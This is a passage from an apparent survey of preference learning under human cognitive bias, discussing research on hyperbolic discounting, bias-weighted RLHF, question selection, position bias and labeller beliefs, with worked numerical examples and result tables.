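Economists call hyperbolic discounters sophisticated if they foresee this change of mind and naive if they don't. The learner considers many possible people, with different utilities, beliefs, levels of noise and values of k, who may be naive, sophisticated or not discounters at all. It calculates how likely each would be to behave as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each.

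In one scenario, Alice sets off for lunch by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch slightly closer to where she started.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a naive discounter could end up doing this. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 points when she arrives and −2 a step later, the cafe is worth 2 points and then 6, and k is 1 per step. At the start, the closer doughnut shop is four steps away and the cafe is seven. The doughnuts are worth 6/5 − 2/6 = 0.87 and the cafe 2/8 + 6/9 = 0.92, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second doughnut shop, two steps from the cafe, the doughnuts are worth 6 − 2/2 = 5 and the cafe 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2, so she goes in.

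The learner concludes from Alice's walk that either her behaviour is very noisy, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than doughnuts. If she liked the cafe less, she wouldn't have set off for it, and if she liked it much more, she would have walked past the doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by a long detour that avoided the doughnut shop. A learner that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their learner gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the person prefers the cafe (margin of error 7 points), so opinion may have been evenly split. Agreement among people also can't show that an inference is correct, since they may share a mistaken theory of why people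 eat doughnuts. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard should be a priority.

The same detour has other explanations. When a noodle shop on the route was closed, some judges thought the person had been heading there and didn't know. The learner also rated this explanation as plausible. To tell self-control from ignorance, it would need evidence about what the person knew.

The result also depends on a value judgment. "Prefers the cafe" means that the cafe has the higher total utility before discounting, so the learned preference matches what the person plans from a distance, not what they choose at the shop door. Bernheim and Rangel argued that a person's choices can't show which of the two to trust.

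A bias can even make choices more informative, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole no matter which reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from her choice which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to get the larger one.

### Learning the bias itself

A list of biases helps only if it includes the right ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019) tried to avoid needing a list by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts the person's moves. The researchers inferred unknown rewards by adjusting the network's reward inputs until the predicted moves matched the observed ones.

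They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, so they tested two more assumptions, one at a time.

- **Known goals:** the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks and then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- **Near-rationality:** the person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfectly rational planner, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

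The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move could slip sideways. There were six kinds: a rational one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one that was underconfident. The researchers also made a noisy version of each. The learner received 8,000 sets of behaviour and, in the known-goals version, the true rewards for 7,000 of them.

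The researchers scored each method by the reward a machine would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| How the learner models the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on rational behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network trained on rational behaviour with noise | 74.6% | 84.8% |
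| Network that learns the bias from known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network that learns the bias assuming near-rationality | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact calculation assuming rationality, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Across all twelve people, both ways of learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions, but much of that advantage comes from modeling the noise correctly. When people behaved without noise, a network that assumed rationality did as well as one that had learned from known goals. With noise, the network that had learned from known goals scored about 8 points higher than one that assumed noisy rationality, mostly because the score for the two hyperbolic discounters rose from about 76% to 99%.

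The last row shows the main practical problem. Without noise, an exact calculation that wrongly treated everyone as rational beat the networks that had learned the actual biases, because the networks were only approximate planners. Shah and colleagues reported "mixed findings" and said that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between relying only on data and relying on what is already known about human biases.

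They also tried the near-rational version without first training the network to be rational. For the rational person, this version predicted moves on new grids better than any other method, with 72% accuracy, against 64% for the next best. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. As Christiano had warned, a learner can predict well and still get the goal almost completely wrong.

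Better networks might reduce the planning errors, but they wouldn't show that a bias carries over from one task to another. It carried over in the simulations because the researchers programmed each simulated person with one fixed bias. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong and think real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Does a bias measured on one sample hold on another?

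Psychologists can test this with gambles, because they have large collections of choices from different people on similar problems. One comes from CPC15, a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles. Erev, Ert and colleagues explain in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* that they hand-picked 30 problems to reproduce 14 known departures from maximising average winnings, then drew 60 more at random from the same space of possible problems. According to *The Basic Task*, a Hebrew University of Jerusalem page for entrants, the organisers used the same algorithm to select the problems they published and those they kept for the final test. In total there were 150 problems, which students answered in laboratories at two Israeli universities.

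The hand-picked problems suggest that biases vary in size. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 20% of people chose an 80% chance of 4,000 over a certain 3,000. When the probabilities were cut to 20% and 25%, 65% chose the larger prize, a difference of 45 percentage points. Among the students, who were offered prizes of 4 and 3 in the same two problems, 42% and 61% chose the larger prize, a difference of 19 points.

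The students' choices also changed with experience. Each student made 25 choices on a problem, the first five without seeing the results. By the last five, 65% of them chose the 80% chance of 4 over the certain 3, up from 42%. If the goal is to win as much as possible on average, the gamble is the better choice, and the students were too cautious at first. A learner that corrected their later choices for this early caution would overestimate how much they liked the gamble.

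The other main collection, choices13k, is far larger. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 problems by the CPC15 procedure and drew 13,006 of them at random. They added no problems chosen to show a bias. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants made ten choices per problem instead of 25, and each problem had 16 participants on average. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* later used this collection to search for new theories of risky choice.

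Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. They also included a third collection, CPC18, which extends CPC15. According to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), CPC18's additional problems were drawn at random and the participants again came from the same two universities.

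The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when a network predicted what share of people would choose a gamble. Each figure is the square root of a mean squared error that Thomas and colleagues report, measured on problems the network hadn't trained on. All the networks had first trained on artificial answers from an existing psychological model.

| Network | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
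|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CPC15 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Trained on choices13k | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Trained on CPC15, with added noise | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

The network trained on CPC15 did almost as well on new problems from CPC18, but its error more than doubled on choices13k. So its training helped it predict how similar students in similar laboratories would answer new questions, but it predicted online workers' choices much less well. The workers also had different pay and fewer rounds of feedback, so we can't tell which difference increased the error.

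Thomas and colleagues found a clue in problems where one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching at least one. Anyone who understands the gambles and wants more money should take the dominant one. In 95% of these problems in CPC15, people chose the dominant gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

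They therefore tried adding noise to the predictions of the network trained on CPC15. If that network predicts that a share p of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted prediction is

$$p' = 0.276\times 0.5 + 0.724\,\sigma\!\left(0.62\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The first term represents 27.6% of people guessing at random. The factor of 0.62 makes everyone else less decisive. A prediction of 95% becomes 76%, and one of 70% becomes 59%. With only these two numbers added, the network's error on choices13k fell from 16.6 points to 12.4.

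This would be fairly harmless for a learner trying to recover preferences, because the formula never moves a prediction across 50%. Each pair of options would keep its order, and only the estimated gap between them would change, in this case from 2.9 to 1.2 when 95% becomes 76%. However, noise doesn't explain the whole difference between the collections. The students also shouldn't automatically be the standard, since Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that people in laboratories often fail to follow instructions too.

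Thomas and colleagues estimated the noise from the choices13k answers themselves, so a learner facing a new group of people would have to estimate it again. Dominated gambles are convenient for this because the learner can recognise a wrong answer without knowing how much anyone dislikes risk. They can't be used to check risk aversion itself, because there is no correct level of risk aversion to compare people with.

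### Giving less weight to comparisons that look biased

Instead of modelling how a bias changes each choice, a learner can trust some choices less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with the rationality parameter β, which multiplies the utility gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues set it separately:

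$$\beta_i=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D_i)\big)$$

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two tests, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with a 30% probability of bias then has a β of 0.95, while one with 50% has a β of 0.05 and hardly affects the fit.

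The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who answers correctly has given useful evidence, so that answer should keep its full weight.

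Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They simulated labellers who by default chose the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and used it to train a small language model, Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger set. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

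| Biased to correct labels | Same β for every comparison | Separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results with a constant β were just as bad at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as at 1, and the mathematics explains why. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the fit ranks the correct answer higher only if

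$$\beta_{\text{correct}}>3\,\beta_{\text{biased}}$$

No constant β can satisfy this, and neither can one that depends only on the question. When Horter and colleagues tried the latter on the smaller set, the language model gave the correct answer only 9.4% of the time.

How well the method works depends on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to tune θ and k. On the larger set, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

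The learned correction carried over modestly to other questions. A language model trained on the smaller set chose the correct answer to 44.3% of the anchoring questions from the larger set, compared with 37.7% for the original model. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on an initial figure or impression. The test used only 100 questions and one type of bias.

These experiments show that a good judge can make up for bad labels when training a reward model, but they don't show how much the labels contributed, because Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on the judge's verdicts alone. At 3 to 1, the labels alone favoured the wrong answer to every question, so the improvement over standard training had to come from the judge. The labels might contribute much more with real labellers, who are often right on questions the judge can't answer.

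The method also assumes that people have true preferences which bias sometimes hides, and that the judge can tell when this happens. These assumptions are reasonable for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer. But when a labeller prefers a long answer to a short one, the judge has no correct answer to check against and may substitute its own preference for the labeller's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-established psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. A developer who knows which comparisons mislead people could also present them differently and let the labeller choose again.

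## Which questions should be asked, and how?

Correcting a biased answer requires knowing how people go wrong. A learner that chooses its own questions can instead try to ask ones that people answer well. In active query selection, the learner picks each question based on earlier answers. Most methods are designed to learn as much as possible from as few answers as possible, which can lead the learner to ask the questions where bias is most harmful.

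### The most informative question

A household robot might have to learn how fast its owner would like it to move when it reaches for a plate. Her ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a popular method called volume removal leads the robot to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds. But she can hardly tell those two speeds apart, so her answer will be little better than a guess.

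They recommend asking the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I(\omega;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid\omega,Q)\big]$$

Q is the question, q is the answer and ω stands for the person's utility function. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the utility functions the learner thinks she might have. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer with confidence but whose answer the learner can't predict.

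Suppose the owner's utility falls by 1 point for each metre per second between the robot's speed and her ideal, she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the learner initially assigns every ideal the same probability. The first term is then 1 bit for any pair of speeds placed evenly around 5. If the robot offers 4.9 and 5.1, she picks the one nearer her ideal only 55% of the time, and the expected gain is about 0.007 bits. Offering 2 and 8 raises the expected gain to about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much, because most possible owners clearly prefer one of the two.

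Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal has a stranger defect, which is that it gives the highest possible score to a choice between two identical options. The method scores a question highly when each utility function gives the person's answer a low probability, and with identical options that probability is only a half. Volume removal works in practice because the computer's search usually settles on another question first. Information gain gives a choice between identical options a score of zero.

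In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. Participants in simulated tasks and in experiments with a real robot also reported that the questions chosen by information gain were easier. The team added a stopping rule that subtracts a penalty for asking each question from its expected gain and ends the questioning when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

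They call a question easy when its options differ a lot in utility. Maximising information gain leads a learner to choose easy questions mainly at the start, when it knows little. Once it has a fairly precise estimate of a utility gap, the expected gain from asking again is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)s², where p is the chance that the person picks the first option and s is the standard error of the estimate. For the same standard error, a question about two equally good options is 5.5 times as informative as one about options whose utilities differ by 3. A learner that keeps maximising information will therefore tend to move on to questions whose options are almost equally good.

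### What a small bias does to a near-tie

Suppose labellers favour whichever answer they see first, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it. The table shows how often they choose answer A over answer B under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Utility of A minus utility of B | No bias | A shown first | A shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 92% |

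When the answers are equally good, the 62% is due entirely to the order. When A is better by 3, the bias raises the rate only from 95% to 97%. With unlimited data, a learner that always shows A first will overestimate A's advantage over B by 0.5, so it will rank the two incorrectly only when B is better by less than 0.5.

Easy questions are safer for learning which option is better, but they reveal little about how much better it is. Distinguishing a gap of 0 from one of 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 67 answers, while distinguishing a gap of 3 from one of 3.5 takes about 550. A learner can estimate a large difference with fewer answers by adding up a chain of smaller ones, but the questions in that chain are harder and so more exposed to bias.

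Information gain does not reveal position bias, because the learner calculates it from its own choice model. If that model has no term for position, every answer to a near-tie counts as evidence about utility. After 400 answers with A always first, the learner will estimate a utility gap of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. It will then treat A as clearly better, although the labellers have no preference. Always showing the current favourite first makes the problem worse, since a challenger must be better by more than 0.5 to win most of its comparisons.

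### Asking in both orders

The remedy for position bias is simple. Write g for the utility of A minus the utility of B, and b for the bias towards the answer shown first. The log-odds of choosing A are g + b when A comes first and g − b when it comes second, so averaging them removes the bias:

$$\frac{(g+b)+(g-b)}{2}=g$$

If A wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 and −0.2. Their average, 0.3, is the true gap between the two answers, and half their difference, 0.5, is the bias. This works even if the bias varies from one pair of answers to another, as long as it is equally strong in both orders for any given pair.

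Averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds gives a smaller gap. Suppose the gap is 1 and the bias is 2, so that A wins 95% of the time when first and 27% when second. The log-odds average to 1, but the percentages average to 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45 in the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers are in effect averaging the percentages when they shuffle the order at random and don't record it. The better answer stays ahead in each pair, but its lead looks too small, and the order becomes part of the hidden context. Researchers who record the order can add a term for it to the model.

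Experimenters call this counterbalancing. Goldin and Reck also varied a frame, but they did so to find people who ignore it, whereas counterbalancing uses everyone's answers and assumes that the frame shifts them equally in both directions. In practice, someone who sees the same pair twice may remember her first answer and repeat it. Showing the two orders to different people avoids this, but the result then describes the group and not any one member.

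Counterbalancing works only for features that the designer can vary. The online bank could put its "recommended" label beside plan A on half of the customer's visits and beside plan B on the other half. A developer can't swap the tone of two chatbot answers so easily, because the tone is part of the answer. A language model could rewrite the hesitant answer to sound confident, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add jargon or flattery, but the rewriting may change more than the tone. Rearranging the page also can't remove a false belief that the labeller already holds.

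### Decisions under uncertainty

Watching people make real decisions is less artificial than asking them questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, showed that these decisions reveal more about people's preferences when they don't know all the facts. Suppose a health official must decide whether to quarantine travellers. If each traveller has a perfectly accurate test result, any sensible official will quarantine the infected ones and release the rest, whether she cares more about public health or freedom of movement. Her decisions reveal which she cares about more only when she isn't sure who is infected.

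Let q be the probability that a traveller is infected. Laidlaw and Russell write c for the cost of quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c for the cost of releasing an infected one. Releasing the traveller has an expected cost of q(1 − c), and quarantine has an expected cost of (1 − q)c. The official does best to quarantine when

$$q(1-c)\ge(1-q)c,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q\ge c$$

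If she quarantines everyone with at least a 10% chance of infection, then c is 0.1, and she treats releasing an infected traveller as nine times as bad as quarantining a healthy one. The learner only has to find the probability at which her decision changes.

The number of decisions the learner needs to find the threshold c is proportional to 1/(p_c ε), where ε is the acceptable margin of error and p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If infection probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes on the order of 1,000. If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

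This doesn't have to conflict with the advice to ask easy questions, because a person can be unsure of the facts and still find the choice easy. If a traveller has a 30% chance of infection, an official with a threshold of 10% and one with a threshold of 60% both know what to do, and they do opposite things. That makes the case a good question by the standard of Bıyık and colleagues. There is a conflict when the learner wants precision. The difference between the two expected costs is exactly q − c, so the cases that locate the threshold most precisely are near-ties, which are hard for the person deciding.

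A small bias can then matter a good deal. Suppose the quarantine box on the official's form is already ticked, which tips her decision whenever the expected costs differ by less than 0.05. She will quarantine travellers once their chance of infection reaches 5% instead of 10%, and the learner will infer that she considers a missed infection 19 times, rather than nine times, as bad as an unnecessary quarantine.

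Laidlaw and Russell allow for one kind of mistake. An official might ignore some of the information she has, for example by looking at where travellers came from but not their symptoms. If the learner knows what she ignores, it can work out the probabilities from the rest and still find c exactly. Under an additional smoothness condition, it doesn't need to know what she ignores.

The method assumes that the learner has the true probabilities and that the official judges them correctly from whatever information she uses. If she thinks a 10% risk of infection is a 20% risk, a learner without that information will infer that she cares more about preventing infection than she does. The same error made an overestimate of train delays look like a dislike of trains.

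### Choosing the kind of feedback

A learner can also choose how people express their preferences. Someone who struggles to steer a robot may have no trouble saying which of two routes is better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that could ask for a demonstration, a comparison between two routes, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot. The learner chose the request with the highest expected information gain.

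Like Horter and colleagues, they used the rationality parameter β, which is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. But they estimated a separate β for each kind of feedback by asking people to pursue a known goal. This is the same kind of calibration as measuring bias on questions with known answers, but it reduces every source of error to one number for each kind of feedback.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks the worse of two routes that differ by 1 in utility. If her β is 1, she has a 27% chance of making that mistake under her true utility function. A learner that sets β to 5 puts the chance at 0.7%, about forty times lower, so it treats a single mistake as much stronger evidence against the correct utility function. Setting β too low makes the learner slow to draw conclusions, which is less harmful.

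Demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when simulated people made few mistakes, but comparisons were better when people made many, even if β was the same for both. A demonstration is a choice among every possible route, and someone who chooses nearly at random will often produce a route that reveals little about her goal. With a comparison, the learner chooses which two routes to show her and can leave out the uninformative ones.

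The team also simulated three systematic biases: short-sightedness, a focus on the most intense moment of an experience, and too much optimism or pessimism about what would happen. When the learner used demonstrations, fitting β improved its estimates for the first two biases but not the third. The best β for optimistic people varied between goals, so a value measured on a known goal was a poor guide to their behaviour when the goal was unknown. Even where fitting helped, it often did much worse than a perfect model of the bias.

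In a small study that followed, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons, because it estimated that demonstrations were unreliable and requested comparisons.

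That result shows how a learner can avoid a bias that affects only one kind of feedback. The result depended on the researchers knowing the goals during calibration, so clumsy steering showed up as mistakes. A calibration test made of driving routes might not reveal a preference for confident answers, and the learner would then go on trusting comparisons of chatbot answers. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as goal-directed choice plus noise.

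### When the answer depends on the other options

The biases discussed so far affect comparisons without changing the underlying utilities, but sometimes people's choices also depend on which other options are available. People tend to choose a good product for $15 when the alternatives are a mediocre one for $10 and an excellent one for $20. If an outstanding product for $25 replaces the mediocre one, they become more likely to choose the excellent one. Psychologists call this the compromise effect, and no fixed ranking of the products can explain it.

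Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, asked how many questions a learner needs if people choose this way. In their model, options lie along a single scale, such as price, and a person offered a fixed number of options always picks the one in a certain position, such as the middle of three. The learner knows neither the scale nor the position.

Suppose a shop sells five wines, at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and a customer always takes the middle-priced of the three she is offered. The learner first offers the $10, $20 and $30 bottles, and she takes the $20 one. The learner replaces it with the $40 bottle, and she takes the $30 one. The learner replaces that with the $50 bottle, and she takes the $40 one. The $10 and $50 bottles remain, and she will never choose either from any three of these wines, because neither can be in the middle.

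The learner can now include the unwanted $10 wine in each of its three-wine questions. She will then choose the cheaper of the other two, so each question works like a comparison of two wines. The learner can sort the remaining wines with the methods computers use to sort lists, then ask one more question to find which position she chooses.

The total number of questions grows in proportion to n log n for n options, the same rate as for a person with an ordinary ranking. For 1,000 wines, that is on the order of 10,000 questions, though there are more than 166 million possible sets of three. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the same rate applies to a population whose members choose different positions, under certain conditions. A learner that can only watch people choose from random sets needs far more data.

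The result means that choices which depend on the other options needn't be hard to predict if the learner can design the sets. But it assumes that the options lie on one scale and that an individual's choices don't vary randomly. It also recovers how someone chooses, which is different from what they prefer. The learner learns that the customer takes the middle wine and can predict her choice from any three, but doesn't learn which of the five she would most enjoy. If the learner had used the $50 bottle as padding, the customer would have seemed to prefer more expensive wines to cheaper ones.

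### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A designer can try to make people choose as the model predicts, instead of looking for a better model of how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with a delivery game. A vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a point or two for each move. Participants learned the scoring and then compared short clips, most of them three moves long.

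The team considered three models of how people compare clips. Under the partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues used, people prefer the clip with more points earned during it. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip with fewer departures from the best possible play. These two models make different predictions when one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination and another drives straight towards its destination but doesn't reach it before the clip ends. Under the third model, change in expected return, people compare how much each clip changes the expected final score, assuming the best possible play afterwards. This model makes the same predictions as the regret model unless chance affects where the vehicle goes.

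One intervention displayed the relevant number for each clip, which is possible only if the designer already knows the reward function. Another taught people to calculate that number and gave them practice with feedback. A third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

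The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparing clips from a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
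| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number and training both had large effects. Training people in regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. Changing the question shifted people towards partial return by about 10 percentage points but had no clear effect for regret, which already fitted most people's answers. The team then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that regret and change in expected return could predict different answers. Neither of the questions designed for these two models significantly improved its model's fit, and the one meant to favour change in expected return moved people towards regret instead.

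The smaller effects need more evidence. Each group had only nine or ten people, but the significance tests treated their comparisons as independent observations, so one or two unusual people could have produced some of the differences. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment for failing attention or comprehension checks.

Closer agreement with a model usually led to a better reward function, but not always. When people were trained to follow the partial return model, the reward functions learned from their answers produced relatively poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because even when people follow it, their answers may not contain enough information to determine the reward function.

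The team also shuffled which clip came first and, before fitting, added a copy of every answer with the clips swapped. The copies stop the learner from treating position as part of the reward. They don't replace asking people in both orders, because each copy only repeats an answer that still reflects the order the person saw.

A more basic objection is that influencing people's answers to fit a model may also change their preferences. The researchers say they changed only how people turn a reward function into an answer. They could check this in the game because they had taught everyone the same scoring, but that check isn't possible when nobody knows a labeller's values. If a developer trains a labeller to prefer cautious chatbot answers and she then chooses them, the developer may have measured only the effect of the training.

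The participants' opinions give some support to this objection. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for people trained in regret and 4.2 for people trained in partial return, so the second group followed a rule they only partly agreed with. During training, the researchers had told that group not to choose a path because it looked likely to score more later, even though that is a sensible reason to prefer it.

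The defence is that no wording is neutral. A labeller asked "Which do you prefer?" has to decide whether the developer wants to know which answer she enjoyed more, which is truer or which is more useful to others, and different labellers will decide differently. A precise question at least makes the standard explicit. It is easier to justify when it specifies what the person should judge, such as the whole journey or only the clip, than when it tells her which outcome to value. If people's natural answers already fit another model better, as they fitted the regret model here, it is safer to change the model.

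### What labellers believe about the system

People who judge an AI system's behaviour may also be predicting what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller comparing clips of the two routes will prefer the short road if she trusts the car to steer well. If the trained car then steers badly and drives off the cliff, her answer will have contributed to the crash, even though her values were fine and she saw exactly what happened in both clips.

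To test whether people answer this way, the researchers asked participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each of 15 pairs showed a quicker, riskier drive and a slower, more careful one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely and obey the rules, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Each group had 46 members after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups.

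People who had seen the crashes favoured the careful drives more than people who had seen the safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will give the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

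The crash video could have made people think about accidents in general instead of changing what they believed about this car, so the researchers asked what skills the car still needed to learn and had the language model GPT-4 rate the replies. The group that saw crashes expressed more concern about the car's safety. This makes a change in beliefs plausible, but a general fear of accidents could produce similar replies.

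Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much a false belief can cost. Suppose a labeller misjudges by δ points how well things will go after one particular action. In a simplified setting with noiseless answers and a system that obeys every preference, they proved that

$$J_{\text{trained}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{best}}-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is the expected total reward and γ is the weight on a reward one step later. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost up to 10.

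In simulations, a vehicle crossed a grid with cliffs while making some of its moves at random. When half of its moves were random, its average score was −8.45 with labels based on an assumption of perfect control and −7.36 with labels based on the correct level of randomness. When the vehicle had perfect control, labels based on an assumption that half its moves would be random lowered its score from 7.92 to 3.47. But correct assumptions didn't always lead to higher scores. With 10% random moves, the vehicle scored 3.11 with labels based on perfect control and 1.47 with labels based on the correct level.

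Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the system's known limitations, or regularly showing them examples of what it currently does. The examples must be representative, since a developer could get the answers it wanted by choosing examples that hide failures. Informing labellers about the system is a more defensible way to influence their answers than teaching them a rule, because it gives them true information and leaves the judgment to them. Their answers also meet the standard of informed choice better than those of people who have to guess what the car can do.

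Marklund and Van Roy dealt with false beliefs by estimating them along with the reward function. Showing labellers what the system does may make this easier, but their beliefs still have to be estimated, because people who watch the same video can expect different things.

### Sampling answers from language models

Developers who collect comparisons for language models choose questions by deciding how to generate the two answers that a labeller will see. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a way to generate these pairs so that each label improves the model more. In tests, it reduced the labelling and computation needed by over 40% in one training setup. It also produced models that scored higher than those from other sampling methods while staying closer to their original behaviour.

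The tests used a reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, both to replace human labellers and to score the results. This is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, since the same model scored every method. But it can't show whether people would find the chosen pairs hard to judge or answer them with more bias. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, a better sampling method will simply help the language model learn to write them sooner.

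*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) also aims for efficiency, but for statistical models with a limited number of parameters. Its algorithm decides after each answer whether to repeat the comparison or move to a new one. If people are right more often than wrong by a fixed margin on every comparison, halving the permitted error takes only a constant number of extra answers per parameter. In a test that predicted the success of crowdfunding campaigns, replacing some ordinary data with comparisons improved accuracy when ordinary data were scarce.

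Their guarantee about the number of answers fails if bias leads most people to choose the worse option in some comparison. With a position bias of 0.5, that happens whenever the better option comes second and is ahead by less than 0.5. A search that narrows toward the exact answer will eventually reach such comparisons.

By contrast, the weights that Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025 target a distortion caused by near-duplicate answers, and those that Horter and colleagues proposed in 2026 target human bias. But both methods reweight comparisons that people have already made instead of choosing which ones to show.

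Efficient sampling can still help with bias, because the money it saves can pay for better questions. If *PILAF*'s 40% saving applied in full to human labels, it would pay for repeating two thirds of the remaining comparisons with the answers in the opposite order.

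## Can preferences over extreme outcomes be tested?

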